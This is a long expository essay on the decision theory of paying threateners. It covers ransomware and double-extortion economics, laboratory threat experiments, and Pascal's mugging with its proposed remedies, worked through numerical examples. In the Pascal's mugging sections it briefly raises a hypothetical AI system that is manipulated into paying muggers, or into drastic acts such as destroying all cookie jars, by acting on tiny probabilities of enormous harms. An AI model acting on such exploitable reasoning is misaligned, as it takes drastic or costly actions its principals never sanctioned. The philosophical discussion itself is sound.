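Ransomware is a better test of whether payment works, because victims usually find out quickly whether their files open again. But victims often keep attacks secret, and the figures in Cartwright and colleagues' 2019 paper are rough. Estimates of the share of victims who paid the CryptoLocker ransom range from 2 to 40 percent. If each ransom was $500, the criminals collected an average of between $10 and $200 per victim, so an attack that cost them $50 per victim might have lost money or made a large profit.

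The evidence on q is mostly anecdotal. The University of Calgary paid $20,000 and recovered its files, and the makers of the ransomware CryptoWall were known for keeping their word. Other victims received genuine keys and apparently sincere help but still couldn't open all their files. Cartwright and colleagues note that someone who loses files is likely to write only that the criminals destroyed them. Readers can't tell whether the victim refused, offered too little, or paid in full and got a faulty key, so they can't tell whether the complaint is evidence about p or q.

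Reports that paying works also help the criminals. In 2015, an FBI agent said that the bureau often advised people to just pay the ransom. Even if this was good advice for each victim, it made later victims more likely to pay, which made later attacks more profitable.

Cartwright and colleagues also adapt Lapan and Sandler's hostage game to ransomware. In their version, the potential victim, rather than a government, decides how much to spend on protection. Paying doesn't undo all the damage, because the victim still faces lost working time and repairs.

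Suppose a firm would lose $100,000 without its files, and would still suffer $30,000 of damage if it paid and got them back. It should then pay at most $70,000. If the criminal collects that much from a successful attack and loses $5,000 on a failed one, he gains on average unless the firm's defences stop more than 93 percent of attacks. A good backup is a simpler protection, because if the firm can restore the files itself, paying would prevent almost none of the damage it still suffers, and it has little reason to pay.

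Backups make ransomware less profitable and payments make it more profitable, so each firm's choice affects other firms. A firm that considers only its own losses ignores these effects. Cartwright and colleagues see this as an argument for governments or others to intervene.

The paper's payment figures describe early attacks, many of them on individuals asked for a few hundred dollars. The paper already noted a shift towards large organisations, which have more to lose and can spend more on advice. The 2-to-40-percent range is therefore a poor guide to how often a company would pay today, and CryptoWall's good reputation doesn't show how an unknown gang would behave.

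### Double extortion

In double extortion, criminals copy the victim's data before locking it, then demand money both for the key and for a promise to delete the copy. Backups don't help with the second demand. The victim can test a key by opening some files, but can't check that the copy is gone, since a gang that keeps the data can send the same message as one that deletes it.

The payment rule still works for several harms if the victim adds up how much paying reduces the expected loss from each. Suppose a gang demands $100,000 from a company that has good backups but would lose $400,000 if its customers' records became public. The company should pay only if paying lowers the probability of a leak by more than 25 percentage points. If it puts the probability without payment (p) at 0.7, the probability with payment (q) must be below 0.45.

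Suppose the company has no backups, losing the files would cost it another $200,000, and paying would give it a 90 percent chance of recovering them. The decryption key alone is then worth $180,000 on average, so the company should pay even if it considers the promise of deletion worthless. The success of such payments is not evidence that the gang also deletes what it has stolen.

Reputation is a weaker safeguard when a company pays to keep stolen data private than when it pays for a decryption key. A gang that publishes data after being paid will deter later victims from paying, so it has some reason not to publish. But it can sell the records privately, and the company may never learn who leaked them. Paying in instalments doesn't help either, because the gang still has a copy of any data it returns.

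The gang can also come back for more money. If the company expects a 30 percent chance of having to pay a second $100,000, the expected cost of giving in rises to $130,000. To be worthwhile, payment must then cut the risk of a leak by at least 32.5 percentage points. A few quiet months after paying shouldn't reassure the company much, because a gang planning a second demand would be quiet too.

### Threats in the laboratory

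Experimenters can observe refusals and punishments directly, which makes p much easier to measure. In *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025), 294 people at Virginia Tech played a game for small sums. The first player either shares $20 or grabs most of it. If she grabs, the second player can accept what is left or punish her, which leaves both with nothing.

In one version, sharing gives the first player $9 and the second $11, while an accepted grab gives them $19 and $1. Punishing a grab therefore costs the second player $1. In the other four versions, it costs $2 to $5. In all five, the first player gets $10 less from sharing than from an accepted grab. The participants played 20 rounds with changing partners and were paid for one round chosen at random.

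In half the sessions, the second player could begin by sending the first player any message. Just over half of the messages contained a threat to punish. In a separate, longer game, the first player had to grab twice, and the second player could write only after the first grab.

| Condition | First player shared | Second player punished a grab |
|---|---|---|
| No messages, both games | 41% | 30% |
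| Messages allowed, both games | 58% | 30% |
| Short game, message with a threat | 66% | 43% |
| Short game, other message | 46% | 18% |

Stated threats predicted punishment, although 57 percent of the threats that failed were bluffs. Results were similar in the longer game, where punishment followed 43 percent of defied threats and 23 percent of other grabs. Allowing messages didn't change the overall rate of punishment, but mainly helped first players tell likely punishers from others.

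Dufwenberg and colleagues explain this by anger. A player who has made a threat expects the other to share, so a grab frustrates him more and makes him more willing to pay for revenge. The results fit this theory: after allowing for the cost of punishing, the same player's odds of punishing were about 3.4 times as high when he had made a threat as when he hadn't. But players chose their own messages, so some may have written threats because they had already decided to punish.

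The participants' stated beliefs suggest that threats also exaggerate the danger. In the short game without messages, first players put the chance of punishment at 41 percent on average, and second players planned to punish with a probability of 38 percent. With messages, the first players' estimate rose to 60 percent, but the second players' planned probability rose only to 45 percent. A target may therefore be right to raise his estimate of p after reading a threat, but he may raise it too far.

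A first player who cares only about money should share if the chance of punishment is above 53 percent in the version with $1 punishments, or above 67 percent in the version with $5 punishments. After a threat, the chance averaged 43 percent, so grabbing usually paid better, though perhaps not when punishment was cheapest. In the short game without messages, second players punished 65 percent of grabs when it cost them $1 and only 8 percent when it cost them $5.

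The experiment can't measure q, because the game ends as soon as the first player shares. It also leaves out most of Bob's other doubts. The players knew that their partner existed and could punish them, and they knew what punishing them would cost him. They could meet only conditional threateners and bluffers, and nobody risked more than $19.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019) describes one by Croson and colleagues in which people who threatened to reject low offers received better offers and were more likely to reject the low ones. In another, by Masclet and colleagues, threats made people contribute more to a common fund, but the effect weakened with repetition. Ellingsen and Johannesson found that people tended to keep promises but not to carry out threats. However, only five of the threats in their experiment could be tested, and the players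 carried out one of them.

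## Unlikely threateners and very large threatened harms

The participants in Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiment knew that their partners could punish them. Other targets are almost certain that the threatener cannot carry out his threat. The payment rule can still favour paying him if the threatened harm is large enough, even though ignoring him seems sensible.

### A threat and a promise

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. For the threat to be true, our world would have to be a computer simulation, and the stranger would need contact with someone outside it. The carets are a notation for enormous numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

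The name "Pascal's mugging" comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. The harm the stranger threatens is finite, so objections to reasoning with infinities don't apply to it. Most people would dismiss the threat anyway. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI system that would multiply the harm by its probability and act on the result.

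*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger threatens to shoot Pascal but has forgotten his gun, so he offers to repay the contents of Pascal's wallet many times over. Pascal sensibly thinks the mugger is much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger then claims magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, an expected gain of 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

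For a single decision, the arithmetic is the same whether the target faces a threat, as in Yudkowsky's story, or a promise, as in Bostrom's. The difference matters when the target chooses a payment policy. Yudkowsky's target then has a reason to refuse that Bostrom's Pascal lacks, because a real threatener who wants money has no reason to approach someone known to refuse all such threats. If Pascal were known to refuse all such promises, he would miss any genuine ones.

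That reason may be too weak, though. Always refusing leads to smaller losses than always paying only if the share of unresponsive threateners is below c/h, which was 10 percent for Alice's button. Suppose the demand is $5, the threat is to kill a trillion people, and Bob regards each death as equivalent to losing $5 million. Refusing would then be better only if the share were below one in a quintillion. If Bob can't be that confident, then by this calculation he should pay everyone who asks, although nearly all of them are bluffing.

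### How fast credence falls

Bob should be more sceptical of larger claims, but the payment rule depends on how much more. Suppose a stranger threatens to kill 1,000 people by magic, and paying him lowers the probability of the harm by one in a trillion. At $5 million per death, paying is worth half a cent. The table shows what paying is worth as the stranger names larger numbers, if p − q falls by a factor of ten, a thousand or a million for every thousandfold increase in the number of people.

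| People threatened | p − q falls tenfold | p − q falls a thousandfold | p − q falls a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | Half a cent | Half a cent | Half a cent |
| 1 million | 50 cents | Half a cent | 0.0005 cents |
| 1 billion | $50 | Half a cent | Less than a millionth of a cent |
| 1 trillion | $5,000 | Half a cent | Less than a billionth of a cent |

If p − q falls only tenfold, a stranger who wants $5 can get it by threatening a billion people, and one who wants more money can threaten a larger number. If p − q falls at least as fast as the number of people threatened rises, threatening more people never helps him.

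Yudkowsky expected credence to fall too slowly to offset larger threatened harms because of how Solomonoff induction, a standard method, assigns probabilities. It gives a hypothesis a lower probability when the shortest computer program that describes it is longer. But a short program can describe a huge number. Adding an arrow to 3^^^3 makes the program only slightly longer, so it reduces the probability modestly while increasing the harm by a vastly larger factor.

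A commenter asked why Bob couldn't choose a probability as small as the harm is large. Yudkowsky replied that a probability has to come from some method. He mentioned the physicists who had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They could not assume it was unlikely just because it would kill so many people.

That is true of bombs, but a mugger chooses his own number and can name a larger one just as easily. Another commenter observed that someone with such powers would probably have better things to do with them than ask for spare change. Both points are good reasons to doubt the stranger, but they apply about equally to a threat against a billion people and a threat against a trillion. They therefore lower all the figures in the table without making credence fall faster as the threatened harm grows. Unless opposite possibilities cancel exactly, some threat will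 still be large enough to favor paying.

### Limiting how bad an outcome can be

One response is to put an upper limit on utility, the number that represents how much an outcome matters to the agent. Gwern's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of an agent whose utility cannot exceed 20 billion units. A mugger who wants 20 units must then convince the agent that he has at least a one-in-a-billion chance of delivering.

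The limit has to be low to help much. If Bob's credence falls as slowly as in the second column of the table, a limit equivalent to 10 billion deaths doesn't protect him, because the stranger can threaten exactly that many people and Bob should then be willing to pay up to about $230. To refuse a demand for $5, Bob would need a limit below about 32 million deaths. With a limit that low, he would regard the death of everyone on Earth as no worse than the death of 32 million people.

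Gwern raises a related problem for gains, which is that an immortal agent at the upper limit of its utility would have no reason to do anything more and might stop moving and starve. Likewise, an agent at its lower limit would not spend a cent to prevent another trillion deaths, even if it were certain that paying would work. If the agent approaches the limit gradually, it doesn't stop suddenly, but it still becomes almost as indifferent. When a commenter said that killing 3^^^^^3 puppies didn't feel much worse than killing 3^^^^3, Yudkowsky gave him a mock prize for insensitivity to scale.

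### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists several suggested cut-offs. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because sensible people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose one in 144,768, and Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion.

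Monton's cut-off would narrowly stop Bostrom's Pascal from paying, but it wouldn't always stop Bob. In the second column of the table, p − q is still one in 100 trillion when the stranger threatens a billion people, so Bob would pay him $5. Buffon's or Condorcet's cut-off would prevent this but would also make Bob ignore some real dangers.

A more basic problem is that any risk looks negligible if one divides it finely enough. Suppose Alice says that if Bob refuses, she will press her button at a random second in the next three hours, and Bob thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she means it. The probability that she presses it in any particular second is about one in 22,000, so if Bob applied Buffon's cut-off to each second, he would ignore the whole threat. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) objects to ignoring improbable possibilities because which ones count as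 improbable depends on how one divides them.

The same thing can happen without a threatener. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that someone in Britain who crosses a road without looking has about an eight-in-a-million chance of serious injury. That is small enough to ignore under Buffon's cut-off, but a person who did it once a day for 70 years would have nearly a one-in-five chance of being seriously injured.

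*How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game that pays K dollars, where K is a whole number drawn at random from −1 up to some very large number. Anyone should play it, because the worst result is losing a dollar. But if the range is wide enough, each outcome's probability falls below the cut-off, and someone who ignores all such outcomes has nothing left to evaluate. Grouping similar outcomes helps with such cases, but *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (Cibinel 2023) argues that any precise rule either still lets some tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs determine the choice or produces circular preferences.

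Other people can also exploit a known cut-off. In Gwern's example, a man ignores probabilities of one in 20 or less. A friend offers to pay him a penny whenever a 20-sided die shows 1 to 19, if he will pay a ruinous sum whenever it shows 20. He accepts because he thinks he can't lose. If his cut-off were lower, the friend would just need a die with more sides.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek still ignores some possibilities, but doesn't choose which ones by probability alone. He compares a man who promises to save a quadrillion people by magic with a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children. In return for some pocket change, the warlord offers to release the medicine if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the man's offer but accept the warlord's, even if both had the same expected value.

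He explains that snow in Los Angeles fits our best understanding of the world, while magic fits only theories that we hardly believe. Bob may ignore an outcome if it could happen only under such theories. This lets him refuse Yudkowsky's stranger without ignoring every unlikely outcome. But Bob still has to choose a cut-off for how little credence a theory must have before he can ignore it. As Kaczmarek admits, the rule also doesn't protect anyone from ordinary lies, since the warlord could destroy the medicine even if it snows.

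### Why some cost is unavoidable

Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of choice has at least one of three faults. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their work gives an example. Someone with one year to live can exchange that year for a ticket that gives her ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise kills her at once. Each further ticket multiplies the years by ten and her chance of surviving by 0.999.

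Each ticket looks well worth taking, but after taking 7,000 of them, her chance of surviving is below one in a thousand. She is reckless if she accepts them all, and timid if she stops at some point no matter how large the next prize is. To avoid both, she would need non-transitive preferences, meaning she could prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

Beckstead and Thomas also describe negative versions of timidity and recklessness, which concern bad outcomes. A reckless target will accept almost any loss to remove a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible harm. Bob seems to make this mistake when he pays the stranger. A limit on utility makes him timid instead. So the awkward results of each remedy don't come only from a badly chosen limit or cut-off.

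### Expecting less influence

Bob could instead keep the payment rule and change his credences. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the number of people hurt should have little correlation with what a random person claims to be able to do. Gwern explains that this helps because, if 20 quadrillion people's lives depend on one person's choice, very few people can be in that person's position. Bob should therefore start by giving himself only about a one-in-20-quadrillion chance of being that person.

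His credence then falls in proportion to the number of people threatened, as in the third column of the table. This penalty isn't enough by itself, because a one-in-N chance of saving N people saves one life on average, and Bob values a life at far more than $5. He also needs to doubt the magic, as he does in the table.

Evidence still changes Bob's decision. Suppose the stranger does something that is a million times more likely if his story is true than if it is false. Paying him is then worth about $5,000 instead of half a cent, whether he threatened a billion people or a trillion. Bob should pay, even though he remains almost certain that the story is false.

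Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, objects that someone who initially gives the claim a small enough probability should still think the stranger is a fraud even after he snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. Gwern objects that stopping global warming could affect trillions of future people, so Hanson's penalty implies that we should start out almost certain that we can't do anything about it.

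The global warming example is less damaging than it looks, because evidence can overcome a starting probability of one in a trillion. If forty independent observations each double the odds, together they multiply the odds by about a trillion. Yudkowsky's objection is harder to answer, because no one could collect enough evidence to overcome odds of 3^^^^3 to one. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* still holds that the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger is extreme confidence that he is lying or mistaken, but it concedes that such confidence doesn't rule out every reckless gamble.

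The agent's credence could also fall faster than the size of the claim grows. Gwern rejects this because a mugger could then ask for a penny 2,000 times, each time making a small promise that the agent finds believable. The agent would accept these offers but refuse a single $20 deal with the same total payoff. Choosing this way isn't clearly a mistake, because a man who can repay a few livres may not be able to repay 20,000, as Bostrom's Pascal noticed.

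### An ordinary armed robber

A remedy is of little use if it also makes Bob ignore real robbers. Suppose a man with a gun demands $100, paying lowers Bob's chance of being killed by 1 percentage point, and Bob values his life at $5 million. Paying is then worth $50,000 to him. None of the remedies changes this, because the harm is far below any reasonable limit on utility, the probability is above all the proposed cut-offs, and Hanson's penalty is negligible when only one life is at stake.

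The results differ if the gun probably isn't loaded. If paying lowers the chance of death by one in 20,000, that reduction is worth $250, so Bob should still hand over $100. Under Buffon's cut-off he must refuse, but under Condorcet's and Monton's he can pay. He can also pay under Kaczmarek's rule, because a loaded gun isn't outlandish.

Hanson's penalty needs more care when an ordinary criminal threatens many people. If the police applied it mechanically to a bomb threat against a stadium holding 50,000 people, they would treat the threat as no more serious than one against a man living alone. They should instead rely on records of how often such threats are genuine. A limit of 32 million deaths works for threats from robbers but would badly mislead a government facing a nuclear threat.

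### Saving the money for a real threat

Another argument is that Bob should keep his money, even though the stranger's threat might be serious, because a real threatener may come later. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* suggested an early form of this argument, that attention to such muggings would interfere with responding to a genuine one. Bob should expect many more false threats than real ones, so if he pays the first, he may have nothing left when a real one comes.

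The argument is weak when the demand is small, because Bob could pay $5 to 2,000 strangers before his $10,000 ran out. Suppose instead that the stranger demands all of it. If later threateners will be no more believable and will threaten no greater harm, Bob gains nothing by saving his money for them. He does slightly better by paying now, since they may never come.

Waiting helps Bob if he might later meet someone with better evidence. Suppose paying that person would reduce the probability of the same harm a million times as much as paying the current threatener would. Bob should then keep his money if he thinks the chance of meeting that person is above one in a million. That threshold seems easy to meet, so he has a good reason to ask for proof before he pays anyone.

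But the stranger can name a larger number in reply. If credence falls as slowly as in the second column, threatening a billion times as many people makes payment a million times as valuable, which cancels the advantage of waiting. If later threateners can also name any number they like, Bob's expected loss may have no definite value, in which case he can't use it to decide whether to wait.

Even when the argument succeeds, it only gives Bob a reason to pay someone else. If he had $5 left and no prospect of meeting a more convincing threatener, he would still hand it to the stranger. To justify refusing in that case, he needs a limit on utility, a rule for ignoring some possibilities, or a credence that falls fast enough as the threatened harm grows.

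## Whether ignorance makes opposite possibilities cancel

Bob might refuse the stranger for a much simpler reason. For all he knows, someone else with the same powers will kill just as many people if he does pay. If he can't tell whether paying or refusing is more dangerous, the two possibilities seem to cancel, and he can keep his $5.

In full, the cancellation argument has three steps:

1. For every possible threatener who would do a certain harm only if Bob refuses, there is another who would do the same harm only if he pays.
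2. Bob has no reason to think either of them more likely, so he should give them equal credence.
3. The probability of the harm is therefore the same whether he pays or refuses. Since p equals q, paying costs him c and protects him from nothing.

Since p − q depends only on conditional and reverse threateners, saying that the opposite possibilities cancel means saying that these two types are equally likely for any size of harm. If this is true, the stranger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

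### From many gods to many muggers

The idea comes from the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Denis Diderot said of the wager that an imam could reason the same way. J. L. Mackie later pointed out that salvation might be found in the church of the Anabaptists, the Mormons or the worshippers of Odin. If a god who rewards one faith punishes the others, belief is a gamble too. Pascal knew of this objection but dismissed it because he thought anyone who cared about the answer would examine the religions in detail.

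Showing that one religion is more credible does little to save Pascal's wager from the many-gods objection, because the wager's rewards are infinite. If one god offers heaven to Catholics and another offers it to Muslims, both faiths have infinite expected value as long as each god has some chance of existing, so expected value can't rank them. The stranger's threat is finite, so opposite possibilities cancel only if they are equally likely. A reverse threatener who is half as likely as the stranger's story offsets only half of the expected harm.

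*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) applies the objection to Pascal's mugging in a dialogue that continues Bostrom's. Pascal first proposes that his credence in the mugger's promise falls as the promise grows, to less than one in x million for x days of bliss. He also assumes that each extra day halves the chance that the mugger will promise that much. On these assumptions, his expected reward is tiny.

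But the mugger brings in a boss, who claims that whenever the mugger promises x days, another 2^x colleagues silently promise the same. The extra promises offset the halving, so the expected reward grows without limit as Pascal adds up the possibilities. It still does if he doubts the boss and divides it by 1,000 quadrillion. A credence that fell exponentially would prevent this, but his only reason for choosing one is that it lets him keep his wallet.

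A bystander then asks how anyone knows that the colleagues are on the mugger's side. One of them might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he declined the offer. Pascal can't see why that is any less likely than the mugger keeping his word.

Hiller and Hasan call a possibility "decision-theoretically salient" once an agent has included it in his calculation. The mugger tricks Pascal into including remote rewards for paying while leaving out the matching rewards for refusing. Pascal may disregard a newly salient possibility, however improbable, only if he had overlooked an equally probable and equally valuable one that follows from the opposite choice. If the mugger adds a series of possibilities, Pascal needs a second series that matches it one to one.

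Scenarios that break the laws of nature can't all have the same minimum probability, though Pascal is tempted to give them one, because some combine several others and must be less likely than their parts. The bystander therefore compares totals. For example, paying makes the wallet more likely to grow wings in the mugger's house and land in the sink there, but keeping it raises the chance of this happening in Pascal's house by just as much.

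Ordinary risks don't cancel out in this way. Driving a car might make the climate slightly better or slightly worse, but worse is more likely, so Pascal shouldn't disregard the risk. The mugger might also knock him out at any of quadrillions of instants, with a negligible probability at each. Stepping back lowers the probability at every instant and creates no equal danger, so Pascal steps back. By the same test, Bob can't dismiss Alice's button. Hiller and Hasan's bystander admits that if the totals for the magical rewards were unequal, Pascal might have to accept the mugger's offer.

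### Ignorance and known equality

Step 2 of the argument goes from "Bob has no reason to think that p differs from q" to "Bob should treat p as equal to q". Sometimes a target has a positive reason to think the two are equal. For example, in the version of Bonanno's story where Mr. T decides Speedy's fate before he can find out whether the money is in the park, paying can't affect the decision. A man who gets a threat in a language he can't read has no such reason. Paying may greatly affect what happens next, but he doesn't know in which direction.

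The difference affects how much information is worth. Suppose Bob thinks that paying Alice is equally likely to lower the probability of harm by 25 percentage points or to raise it by 25. On average, paying gives him no protection, so he refuses. If he could find out which is true, there is a 50% chance he would learn that paying helps, and he would then pay and come out $1,500 ahead. He should therefore spend up to $750 to find out. Speedy's owner should spend nothing, because he already knows the money has no effect.

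Equal credences also don't mean that the actual effects will balance. Greaves's *Cluelessness* uses the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive and everything those children do. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit of value at random, the total after 10,000 effects will be about 80 units from zero on average, and the typical distance grows with the number of effects. But cancellation is a claim about the expected difference between helping and not helping, which can still be zero because nobody has reason to think that helping leads to the better total.

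### How Bob divides the possibilities

Step 2 relies on the principle of indifference, which requires equal credence in mutually exclusive possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. But the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. Greaves gives the example of the colour of a book that someone is about to take from a shelf. The principle gives red a probability of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten colours, including red.

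Bob can get three different answers about Alice in the same way. In the last two rows of the table, he splits the "doesn't" half equally between the two possibilities it contains.

| How Bob divides the possibilities | Paying prevents the harm | Paying causes the harm | p − q | Average gain from paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents, causes, or makes no difference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | −$1,000 |
| Prevents, or doesn't prevent | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.25 | $1,500 |
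| Causes, or doesn't cause | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.25 | −$3,500 |

The three-way division looks the most natural, and it makes the opposite possibilities cancel. But Bob could reasonably list Alice's motives instead. Suppose he thinks of three that would make her a conditional threatener (a reputation for keeping her word, anger at a refusal, and a commitment she can't escape) and only one for each of the other three types. If he gives all six motives equal credence, p − q is one third and he should pay.

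Many philosophers have abandoned the principle because of such results. Greaves thinks this goes too far, because someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should give heads a credence of one half, and the usual way of interpreting medical trials starts from a similar assumption. She concludes that some restricted version of the principle must be true, although nobody knows how to state it for most of the cases that matter. In *Principles of Indifference*, Eva tries to rescue the principle by restating it in terms of which possibilities a person is more confident in.

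### The threat as evidence

Even if conditional and reverse threateners were equally common, one type might be more likely to write to Bob. Suppose half of all conditional threateners send notes asking for money, but only one reverse threatener in 20 does. Senders are then ten times as likely to be conditional threateners as reverse ones. If the two types together make up 22 percent of senders, p − q is 0.18 and Bob should pay.

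Even if rain had smudged the note so that its recipient couldn't tell whether Alice would press the button "if" or "unless" he paid, he should guess "unless", because people who write notes about money usually want the money.

Hiller and Hasan argue that the magic stranger's words shouldn't make Bob more inclined to believe the stranger has powers. A being with such powers would hardly need Bob's money, so the demand is evidence against them. Suppose Bob initially thinks that one stranger in a trillion has such powers, and that those who do are a hundred times less likely than other people to ask him for $5. After the demand, he should think the chance that this stranger has powers is about one in 100 trillion.

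That makes the threat less likely but doesn't supply an equally likely opposite to cancel it. If a powerful being asks Bob for $5, it is slightly more likely to punish him for refusing than for paying, because anyone who asks for something probably wants it. Silent bystanders with secret powers don't restore the balance, because the bystanders who would punish payment only cancel the bystanders who would punish refusal, and the stranger's own threat is still unmatched.

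A defender of cancellation could reply that human habits are no guide to how a being from outside the universe would behave. That is a good reason for Bob to give the stranger's words very little weight, but the opposite possibilities cancel exactly only if he gives them no weight at all.

### When nearly equal is not enough

For Alice's button, the payment rule requires p − q to exceed c/h, or 10 percentage points, so a small imbalance doesn't justify paying. If h is a trillion times c, the threshold falls to one in a trillion. Suppose Bob faces a threat of that size and thinks that conditional and reverse threateners each have a probability of about one in a billion. To be sure that he should refuse, he must know that the conditional threatener is at most 0.1% more likely than the reverse threatener, but nobody can compare such small probabilities that precisely just by thinking about them.

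A commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* thought it extremely unlikely that, whatever the mugger promised or threatened, the probabilities would always balance closely enough to make paying a mistake. But the imbalance might equally favour refusing, which would give Bob a reason to spend money to make sure he never paid by accident.

Someone who knows nothing about a coin can give heads and tails exactly equal credence, even though he expects the coin to be slightly biased. He has no reason to think the bias favours heads, and every way it could do so has an exact counterpart that favours tails. Hiller and Hasan's one-to-one matching is meant to supply this kind of symmetry, so that Pascal doesn't need to estimate either probability. The matching works if paying and refusing are interchangeable in the same way, but they no longer are once somebody has asked for payment.

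### Imbalances that nobody has mentioned

A commenter on *Alternate approaches* said that anyone vulnerable to Pascal's mugging could mug himself. If the stakes are high enough, a tiny imbalance in Bob's credences should determine what he does even if nobody has threatened him. Suppose his credences already favour, by one in a billion, giving $5 to the next passer-by, and h is a trillion times c. He should then hand over the money without being asked. Hiller and Hasan's mugger makes much the same point when he invites readers to imagine that he is secretly the next person they will meet.

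A threat therefore changes Bob's decision only if his other credences are very closely balanced. If they already favour keeping the money by one in a billion, a stranger whose words shift them by one in a trillion should get nothing. In another commenter's example, the existence of monotheism is weak evidence for a god who tortures people forever if they steal from the cookie jar, which might seem to give a well-designed AI system a reason to destroy all cookie jars. The commenter thought that another far-fetched possibility would probably outweigh this one, but that some far-fetched possibility would end up controlling what the system did.

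How people behave doesn't show that the background possibilities balance, though people who believe in cancellation might argue that they must, since nobody lives like this. The same commenter suggested that people resist the mugger because evolution made them wary of cheats, in which case their resistance wouldn't show that their credences balance.

Matching infinitely many possibilities also raises a mathematical problem. Suppose the possibilities form an endless series of gains and losses of one unit: +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. If Bob pairs each gain with the loss after it, every pair comes to zero. If he sets aside the first gain and pairs each loss with the gain after it, one unit is left over. The total therefore depends on how he pairs them. A proof by de Blanc, which another commenter cited, implies that if Bob assigns probabilities by Solomonoff induction and his utility has no limit,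 his expected utility usually has no definite value either.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves separates cases where opposite possibilities cancel from cases where they only seem to. In simple cluelessness, every story about what one act might lead to has an exact counterpart for the other act. Helping an old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but not helping her might do so in the same way. Greaves thinks it is obviously right to give these two possibilities equal credence.

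Complex cluelessness meets three conditions:

- There is some reason to think that one act will tend to have much better unforeseeable consequences.
- There is some reason to think the same about the other act.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetric, and no plausible version of the principle of indifference requires equal credence whenever the arguments on both sides are inconclusive.

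Most real demands for payment are more like the bednet example than the old lady example. A company deciding whether to pay a gang to delete stolen records has to weigh the gang's concern for its reputation against the risk of a second demand. That concern depends on what future victims will hear, and the risk depends on what the gang has learned about the company. The company may be unable to tell which matters more, but that gives it no reason to set p equal to q.

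The magic stranger falls somewhere between the two. Silent beings who might punish either choice are a case of simple cluelessness, but the stranger has given Bob a specific, if weak, reason to think refusing is more dangerous.

Greaves isn't sure how much complex cluelessness should trouble anyone. People face it when they choose a degree or a job, and most decide without much distress.

### Credences without exact values

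Bob may find it arbitrary to put a single number on p − q when he has reasons on both sides. Some philosophers would let him have an imprecise credence, a set of probability functions instead of one. Suppose his evidence seems compatible with every value of p − q from −0.05 to 0.25. His expected gain from paying Alice then ranges from −$1,500 to +$1,500.

Cancellation would instead set p − q at exactly zero, and Bob would conclude that paying loses $1,000. His ignorance also differs from a tie, in which a small discount would make paying better. If Alice lowers her demand to $900, Bob's range moves only to between −$1,400 and +$1,600, so he still can't say whether paying is better.

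According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the standard method when Bob learns something is to update each probability function in his set separately. Suppose his credence that Alice means her threat ranges from 1 to 50 percent, and he then sees evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if she means it as if she doesn't. His range becomes about 91 to 99.9 percent.

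Some philosophers think that a person with no evidence should start with the whole range of credences from 0 to 1. Rinard objects in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that this can make learning impossible. If Bob's set includes credences as close to zero as anyone likes, some of them will still be close to zero after any finite amount of evidence. To learn from evidence, Bob needs to rule out some extreme values at the start, so even an imprecise credence involves a judgement about where the range should end.

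Other critics see no need for ranges. In a reply to *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a commenter preferred to give one probability and note how easily it would change. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* likewise thought there are strong arguments for exact credences. If Bob must choose one number, he should pay at 0.11 and refuse at 0.09, and nothing in his evidence favours either number. But by his own estimate, a mistake that close to the break-even point would cost him only about $100 on average.

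### What different decision rules tell Bob

Bob needs a rule to decide what to do from a range of expected gains. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares six such rules and shows how they differ with a numerical example. Some of them compare the best or worst expected loss from each option, so Bob would need more than the range of p − q to apply them.

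Bob could have the same range in two ways. If he is unsure about the threat, q is 0.30 and p lies between 0.25 and 0.55. His expected cost is then $4,000 if he pays and between $2,500 and $5,500 if he refuses. If he is unsure about Alice's implied promise to spare him, p is 0.30 and q lies between 0.05 and 0.35. His expected cost is then between $1,500 and $4,500 if he pays and $3,000 if he refuses.

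| Rule | Unsure about the threat | Unsure about the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin: choose the option with the better worst case | Pay | Refuse |
| Γ-maximax: choose the option with the better best case | Refuse | Pay |
| Minimax regret: minimise the most he could lose by choosing wrongly | Tie | Tie |
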